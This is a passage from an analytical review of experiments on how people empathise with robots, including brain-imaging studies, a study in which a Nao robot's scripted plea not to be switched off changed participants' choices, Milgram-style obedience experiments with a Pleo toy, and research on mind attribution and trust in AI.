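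Cross and colleagues used a method that can show better than an ordinary scan whether two brain responses are the same. An ordinary scan may not distinguish between two separate groups of cells in one region. The method relies on the fact that cells tend to respond less when the same thing happens twice in a row. If people process a robot's pain with the same cells as a human's, their response to Cozmo's pain should be weaker when they have just seen the woman in pain. Cross and colleagues predicted, in a plan registered in advance, that this weakening would increase after people spent five days with Cozmo.

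After five days of games with Cozmo, participants' brain response to its pain had not increased in any of the seven pain-related regions examined. Participants also did not rate Cozmo's pain as more intense than before, and their sense of closeness to it stayed at 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Leaving out the six who had played for less than two hours did not change the brain results. The study could still have missed a modest effect, and five days of games is not the same as living with a companion robot for years. But together with the Pleo result, it does not support the idea that a short acquaintance with a robot makes people empathise with it more.

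Participants rated Cozmo's pain and pleasure as less intense than the woman's (2.6 against 3.9 out of 5). This complicates comparisons between reactions to humans and robots, because a weaker reaction to a robot may only mean that it expresses pain less convincingly. *Brain Response to a Humanoid Robot* (Chaminade, Zecca and colleagues, 2010), an earlier fMRI study, found less activity in some emotion-related areas when a robot imitated human expressions than when a person made them. That difference may also reflect how well the robot made the expressions.

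### Believing that a face belongs to a robot

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Do we empathize humanoid robots and humans in the same way?*, came closest to removing this difference. They compared responses to faces that participants believed belonged to either patients or humanoid robots designed to look just like people. Participants reported that they understood and shared the robots' pain less than the patients'. EEG showed weaker late responses to the robots' painful expressions, and fMRI showed less activity in the left temporoparietal junction, an area toward the back of the brain that people use to work out what others think and feel.

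This seems inconsistent with the group's experiments on a virtual woman, in which believing that a human controlled her barely affected how people responded. But the tasks were very different. People may chat with a nodding figure out of habit, whatever they believe about it, while their response to a face in pain may depend more on whether they think someone is feeling the pain.

Two other studies also found weaker activity for robots around the temporoparietal junction. For *In our own image?* (2015), Wang and Quadflieg showed 26 people scenes of humans interacting with each other or with robots, and found more activity on the left side for the purely human scenes. In the 2019 study by Krämer's group, activity on the right side rose steadily as figures looked more human. None of the three studies involved anyone mistreating a robot, and the region has other functions, so they cannot show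 what viewers thought about Pleo. But they suggest that researchers looking for brain signs of mind attribution should pay at least as much attention to this area as to the amygdala.

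## Behaviour toward robots and the attribution of minds

Viewers of the Pleo videos watched someone else mistreat a robot. Krämer's group later let people decide how to treat one themselves. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018, with Krämer as the last of six authors) tested whether people would switch off a robot that asked them not to. No ordinary social rule covers this case, since people don't switch each other off, but they do switch off machines every day without thinking about it.

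### A robot that asks to stay on

Eighty-five people, nearly all of them students, spent about ten minutes each with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week of activities with it and then answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The researchers told them the study was testing a new algorithm, but an experimenter in another room was choosing Nao's scripted replies. With some participants Nao was sociable, joking, talking about its coming birthday and claiming to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself. With the others it was functional and just recorded each answer before moving on.

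A voice from a loudspeaker then told participants that saving the data would take a while, and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Nao begged 43 of them to leave it on, saying, "I am scared that it will not brighten up again," and stayed silent with the other 42.

Thirteen of the 43 participants who heard Nao's plea left it on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Whether Nao had been sociable did not clearly affect this choice. The researchers also timed how long the others hesitated before first trying to switch Nao off, excluding the time it spent pleading.

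| Average hesitation in seconds | Nao objected | Nao stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| After a social interaction | 6.19 | 5.05 |
| After a functional interaction | 14.36 | 4.28 |

Horstmann and colleagues had predicted that people would hesitate longest when the sociable robot objected, but they hesitated longest when the functional robot did. The researchers suggest that the outburst clashed with people's impression of the robot as a machine without feelings, and that people needed time to make sense of it. That is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result. Judging from the averages, this group also had only about 14 people, and their times varied so much (a standard deviation of 15.39 seconds) that a few very slow participants may account for most of the difference. Some may simply have been waiting to see what Nao would do next. People who liked technology hesitated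 longer when Nao objected, while people who disliked robots took about the same time whether it objected or not.

The effect on the choice itself is more reliable. The 14 people who left Nao on explained why, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it because of the fear it had expressed, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said that they had a free choice, two wondered whether Nao would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the objection. Still, 30 of the 43 people who heard the plea tried to switch Nao off.

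Participants lost nothing by leaving Nao on. They had finished their tasks, and nobody pressed them to do anything, although they disagreed about whether the loudspeaker message was a request or a free choice. The experiment therefore shows that a plea can change what people do when complying is easy.

### Ordered to shake Pleo

Menne ran two experiments based on Milgram's obedience experiment. Nao gave the orders and Pleo was the victim, so participants had to disobey Nao to spare Pleo.

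In one study, 129 people read a scenario online and imagined teaching Pleo to come and to sing. Pleo fails to learn, and Nao tells them to punish it by shaking it, at first once by the tail and eventually twice by the head. Only 20.2% said they would definitely give the mildest of these punishments. When Menne asked about electric shocks instead, 62% said they would give none.

In the other experiment, 119 other people went through the scene in a laboratory. An experimenter secretly controlled Nao and made sure that Pleo never learned. If participants refused, Nao was to urge them on with Milgram's phrases, and if they asked about Pleo's well-being, it was to tell them that the punishment was painful but did no lasting damage. Nao never had to use the phrases. All but one of the participants shook Pleo, and nobody protested.

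Comparing 20.2% with 99% is somewhat unfair, because the lower figure counts only readers who were certain they would shake Pleo. Across the four punishments, readers put the likelihood at a little under 40% on average, which is still far below what people did in the laboratory. Asking people how they would treat a robot therefore seems to be a poor way to predict what they will do.

The laboratory participants reported more empathy for Pleo when it was on and cried than when it was off and lay still (21.01 against 18.77, on a scale from 7 to 35), but not more pity. They also seemed to frown more when Nao ordered the punishment than while they were teaching Pleo, but expressions were too rare for Menne to test the difference. These reactions had no detectable effect on their behaviour. Participants did not hesitate reliably longer before shaking a Pleo that cried. Women reported more pity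 than men (15.10 against 12.57, on a scale from 5 to 25) but did not hesitate reliably longer, and neither did people with a stronger general tendency to empathise.

Menne suspects that Pleo's protests were too weak to stop anyone. This may be right, since Nao could say it was afraid and Pleo could only cry. But the situations also differed in other ways. Horstmann and colleagues told people they could switch Nao off if they wanted to, while Menne's participants had orders and a task to complete. Some said they had obeyed to help the human researchers. Shaking Pleo by the tail is also mild compared with the abuse in the torture videos. To find out which difference mattered, researchers would need to give the same robot the same plea and order only half of the participants to ignore it.

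Participants in Bartneck's shock experiment also showed compassion and then obeyed, but Bartneck did not measure their compassion. Menne's figures show more clearly that people can feel something for a robot and still do as they are told.

### Asking what the robot feels

Some of Menne's questions come closer to mind attribution. In the video experiment with Pleo, Reeti and the Roomba, viewers rated ten statements such as "I can imagine that the robot had fun". Totals could range from 10 to 50, with high totals meaning pleasant feelings and low totals unpleasant ones.

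| Average rating of the robot's feelings | Friendly video | Torture video |
|---|---|---|
| Pleo | 41.95 | 19.99 |
| Reeti | 42.38 | 21.01 |
| Roomba | 36.19 | 25.94 |
| Robots switched on | 42.22 | 21.11 |
| Robots switched off | 38.12 | 23.52 |

These differences are big, but the last row of the table counts heavily against concluding that viewers thought Pleo was suffering. Viewers gave nearly the same answers about robots that lay silent and motionless throughout, and few adults can have believed that a switched-off robot was enjoying a massage. Viewers were asked which feelings they could imagine, and anyone who understands the scene can answer that, even if they are certain that the robot has no feelings.

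Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, asked about mind more directly. They showed each of 253 people one computer-generated picture of a human or robotic figure. The figure's face was either burned or unharmed, and a hand held out either a taser or a flower. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how capable the figure was of things such as fear, hunger, pleasure and self-awareness.

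They were testing the harm-made mind, an idea from a 2013 study by Ward and colleagues. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, the study found that people attribute minds to whatever they see as a target of harm, even a robot or a corpse. The explanation is that people think of a wrong as involving someone who does it and someone who suffers it, so when they see a wrong, they assume that someone suffered it.

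Küster and Swiderska also found that people attributed more mind to burned figures than to unharmed ones, and the effect did not differ reliably between humans and robots. But their averages only weakly support this finding for robots. The burn raised the robot's score from 2.00 to 2.28 with the taser and from 2.26 to 2.42 with the flower. Differences this small could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. Most of the overall effect came from the human figure offered a flower, whose score rose from 4.05 to 5.37 with the burn.

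The low scores for the robot may matter more than the increase. Even when the robot was burned, participants on average disagreed that it could feel or was conscious. Yet they leaned slightly toward judging it wrong to point a taser at the robot (3.63 on a scale from 1, definitely wrong, to 7, definitely right). They may have disapproved of the person holding the taser, as some viewers of the robot-abuse videos did.

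Küster and Swiderska argue that people attribute more mind to a victim of harm because they perceive pain and feel empathy. Their statistics are compatible with this, but participants answered all the questions after seeing the same picture, so perceiving a mind could also lead people to feel empathy. Not every kind of harm has this effect. In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020), the same two researchers found that people dehumanise a robot when it does the harm.

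### Four explanations of the reactions

Krämer's explanation of why people respond socially to machines is close to ethopoeia. Horstmann and colleagues add that social cues draw people's attention to how a machine communicates and away from the fact that it isn't alive and has no feelings. They also think that people, because they are social animals, are more likely to mistake a thing for a person than the reverse. If this is right, people can pity a robot automatically, without believing anything about its mind.

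Some of Menne's participants described this state. One knew that Pleo was a machine without feelings and shook it, but "still had scruples". Another obeyed because Pleo could not feel pain, yet felt sorry for it "somehow". Some viewers of the spider video similarly called their sympathy irrational. The low mind scores in Küster and Swiderska's experiment are also consistent with this state.

An automatic response explains the switch-off experiment less well. People who waited 14 seconds had plenty of time to remember that Nao was a machine, and those who left it on could say why. Horstmann and colleagues go beyond ethopoeia and propose that the plea made Nao seem to have a will of its own, meaning that people attributed a mind to it, at least for a moment. They had questionnaires on how alive and human-like Nao seemed but did not use them in their analysis, so the proposal remains a guess.

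Perhaps people attribute minds to robots without being aware of it. PsyPost's *The presence of eyes affects perception of mind in robots* describes research in which people associated robots more strongly with having a mind when the robots had eyes. The effect appeared both in what people reported and in an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair ideas. This is some evidence that perceiving a mind can be automatic. But a quick association doesn't show belief, since most people would quickly pair ghosts with old houses whether or not they think ghosts exist. The claim that people attribute minds implicitly is also hard to refute, because its defenders can say that anyone who denies a robot has feelings is attributing them unconsciously. The claim would need to predict something that a mindless social habit does not, and none of these experiments tested such a prediction.

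The best evidence that some people believed the robot could suffer comes from those who left Nao on. One of them, a 21-year-old man, reasoned that fear is a strong emotion and that a good person would not put anyone or anything in a position to experience it. Taken literally, that is a belief about Nao's mind and a moral argument based on it. The belief may not have been firm, though. Participants lost nothing by leaving Nao on, so even someone who thought there was a one-in-twenty chance that it was frightened had enough reason to do so. One of the people who read about Pleo wrote that they were unsure whether it had feelings and would probably be more compassionate if it did.

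Deliberate belief that the robot has feelings explains most participants' behaviour poorly. More than two thirds of those who heard Nao's plea tried to switch it off, and almost everybody shook Pleo. Menne argues from the laboratory participants' reported empathy and frowning that the great majority took Pleo's reactions to be genuine, but also says that they knew they were not causing any pain. The second statement fits their comments much better. Their empathy can't settle the matter, because whether empathy requires belief is itself disputed.

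People also cry at films without believing that anybody has died. They may respond to a tormented robot as they do to a character in a staged scene. This is the best explanation of Menne's ratings of feelings. Viewers could say what the Roomba was "feeling" for the same reason they could say what a cartoon teapot feels. It would also explain why people who felt for Pleo shook it anyway. Menne raises the possibility that readers of the obedience scenario took it as fiction, but uses it to explain why their answers differed so much from what people did in the laboratory.

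The comparison with fiction fits less well when people act on their feelings. A filmgoer who pities a character doesn't try to rescue it, but 13 people left Nao on when it asked them to. Of the 14 people in total who left it on, eight gave pity as a reason and none mentioned a game, which suggests that they weren't just playing along. Viewers' anger at robot abuse doesn't fit neatly either, because much of it was aimed at real people who had kicked a robot.

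Automatic response and response to fiction together account for most of the results, but they are hard to tell apart in these experiments because neither requires a belief that the robot has a mind. Researchers could try to separate them by reminding people, just before Nao's plea, that an actor had scripted it. The reminder should matter little if people were responding as they do to fiction, since audiences know that films have scripts, but more people should switch Nao off if they had half believed the plea. Researchers could also ask each participant afterwards how likely it was that Nao had really been afraid, with "no chance at all" among the possible answers.

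### What people attribute and what machines have

None of these explanations addresses whether a robot has a mind. Horstmann and colleagues write that electronic devices follow instructions from users or programmers and have no will comparable to a human's, whatever people may feel while dealing with them. They could be confident that this was true of the plea in their own experiment, because they had written it. Eight people pitied Nao for a scripted fear. People responded differently to the same robot when an experimenter left out a few words, although its capacity to feel had not changed.

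There are good reasons to think Pleo felt nothing, but they come from what is known about how the toy works, not from people's willingness to shake it.

The distinction is harder to keep in mind with conversational AI, because a language model composes its own replies instead of following a researcher's script. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 people exchange personal questions and answers in writing with a partner whose replies came from either a human or a language model. In the more intimate conversations, people felt closer to the AI than to human partners, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human. The greater closeness apparently arose because the AI's replies contained more self-disclosure.

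Like the experiment with faces that participants believed to be robots', this result is evidence that people's reactions don't depend on cues alone. Belief may matter especially for closeness, since feeling close to someone partly involves thinking that someone is there. Because a label changed how close people felt, their closeness is a poor guide to what the language model was or wasn't experiencing.

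Krämer's recent statements about AI emphasise trust. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Nicole Krämer* (Krämer and Steffen, 2025), Krämer singles out calibrated trust, the degree to which a system's abilities match the trustworthiness the user perceives. Krämer also counts emotion among the human abilities that matter in dealing with AI, as in dealing with another person, along with perception, cognition and behaviour. In June 2026 Krämer supported a German Psychological Society initiative on human-centred AI. RC Trust's *Human centered AI starts with human minds* (2026) lists among its questions how people understand AI systems and when people rely on these systems too much or too little.

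Calibration requires measuring both what the user perceives and what the system can do. Researchers can check whether a chatbot gives correct answers and compare this with how much people trust it. They can also ask people how much fear they see in Nao, but they have no agreed test of how much fear a machine has.
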